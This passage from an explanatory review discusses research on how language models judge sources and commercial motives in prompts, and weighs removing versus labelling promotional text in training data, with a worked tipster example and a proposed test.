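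Allen-Zhu and Li found that marking the junk also worked, but considered it impractical because junk comes from so many websites. The commercial-bias grades from propella-1 could now provide such a mark. But the experiment measured stored facts, and all the biographies used much the same neutral sentences, so it doesn't show whether a mark would stop a model from copying a confident tone.

### How models judge sources in a prompt

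Assistants also read web pages while answering, and how they use those pages gives some idea of what they have learned about sources. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected search results for disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave models one passage supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and recorded which passage the answer agreed with.

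Wan and colleagues found that the models strongly favoured passages relevant to the question. Repeating the question in a sentence at the top made a passage considerably more convincing. Scientific references, a neutral tone and confident wording had no effect or made it slightly less convincing. A tipster could therefore have made a page considerably more convincing by putting "Who will win on Saturday?" at the top, but would have gained little by sounding certain. Wan and colleagues did not show the models the pages' addresses, and developers have since replaced all the models they tested.

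*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 open models two tables with conflicting facts about an invented person, building or product, and attributed each table to an invented source. Eleven models preferred facts from both government agencies and newspapers to those from private individuals and social media users. All 13 tended to favor newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. Repeating a claim from a less trusted source could reverse the preference, which would help touts who all publish the same tip.

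Nothing in the prompts could settle which fact was right. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most of the models still chose one of the two facts more than half the time. The OLMo 2 models gave the new option a probability of about 1% or less. Schuster and colleagues did not include companies, advertisers or tipsters among their sources.

Whether models discount people with something to sell is the subject of *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The study compares models with a theory of how a rational listener treats advice. The theory assumes that a speaker weighs two interests:

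speaker's goal = λ × listener's gain + (1 − λ) × speaker's own gain

Here λ is 1 for a completely unselfish speaker and 0 for a completely selfish one. Suppose half of all bets are good value. An analyst who recommends 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones gives useful advice, because a recommended bet has an 80% chance of being good. A tipster who earns commission might recommend 95% of the good bets and 90% of the bad ones. The tipster's recommendation raises the chance only from 50% to 51%, so a rational listener would almost ignore it.

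The researchers first gave models short invented scenarios about finance, property and medicine that included who was recommending something and how much that person would earn from it. The answers of four leading models without extended reasoning matched the theory's predictions well, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.91. The researchers then used transcripts of 300 real sponsorships from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. The correlation was at most 0.19 for the three models they tested. Reminding the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlation in every case, but to no more than 0.31.

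The measure can't quite show that the models failed to see through real sales talk, although the result looks that way. It tests whether a model's rating of a product follows from its own ratings of the channel's trustworthiness and incentives. A model that distrusted every advertisement equally would also have a correlation near zero. All 300 clips were paid promotions, so motives probably varied less than in the scenarios, which alone would lower the correlation. Wu and colleagues did find that the models usually followed the theory better on the shortest transcripts than on the longest, which suggests that extra detail distracted them from the motive.

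### Removing promotional text or labelling it

The evidence so far suggests that models can use information about sources but often don't when the prompt only implies it. This affects the choice between removing promotional text and labelling it. Suppose again that tipsters wrote 80% of the previews of an evenly matched game and analysts 20%, and that a classifier correctly identifies 90% of each group's pages. The table shows how often a model that predicts the pages perfectly would write "certain to win".

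| What the developer does | Prompt | "Certain to win" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Plain | 73% |
| Removes pages classified as tipsters' | Plain | 31% |
| Labels every page with the classifier | Plain | 73% |
| Labels every page with the classifier | With the "analyst" label | 31% |
| Labels every page without errors | With the "analyst" label | 5% |

Labelling doesn't help on a plain prompt, because the model still predicts tipster text. When the prompt includes the "analyst" label, labelling works exactly as well as removal, because the pages labelled "analyst" are the same ones that removal would have kept. Classifier errors do a lot of harm with either method. The classifier mislabels only 8 of the 80 tipster pages, but these make up almost a third of the pages labelled "analyst".

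Removing promotional text works on every prompt, but it discards information. A product's dimensions, ingredients or price may appear only on its seller's page. A model that has never read sales letters might also be worse at recognising them, which matters if it shops or reads email for a user. Korbak and colleagues argued similarly for keeping toxic text in the data, so that a model can learn from it without imitating it. None of these experiments tested whether removing promotional text makes a model easier to fool.

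Labelling texts by source keeps their information in the training data, but the labels must separate promoters from careful writers. Web addresses are readily available, but one blogging platform can host both kinds of writer, and a newspaper may publish sponsored tips beside its match reports. Grading individual pages would be more precise.

A developer also has to deal with prompts that don't indicate a source. One solution is to add the label of a careful source to the hidden instructions at the start of every chat. Another would be to use only careful, unlabelled writing in the last 10% of training in the two-stage method. The model might then treat careful writing as the default and still know what it had learned from labelled sales pages. This is untested, and Gao and colleagues did not study how their method interacts with post-training.

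Researchers could run a simple first test on the released models. They would give a model the opening of a match preview, preceded by a betting site's address, a statistics site's address or no address, and count the boosters and hedges in each continuation. If the wording hardly changed, labelling sources would be unlikely to control overclaiming. If the wording became more careful only after the statistics site's address, the model would have learned to tell the sources apart, but users who typed plain questions would still get the betting site's tone.
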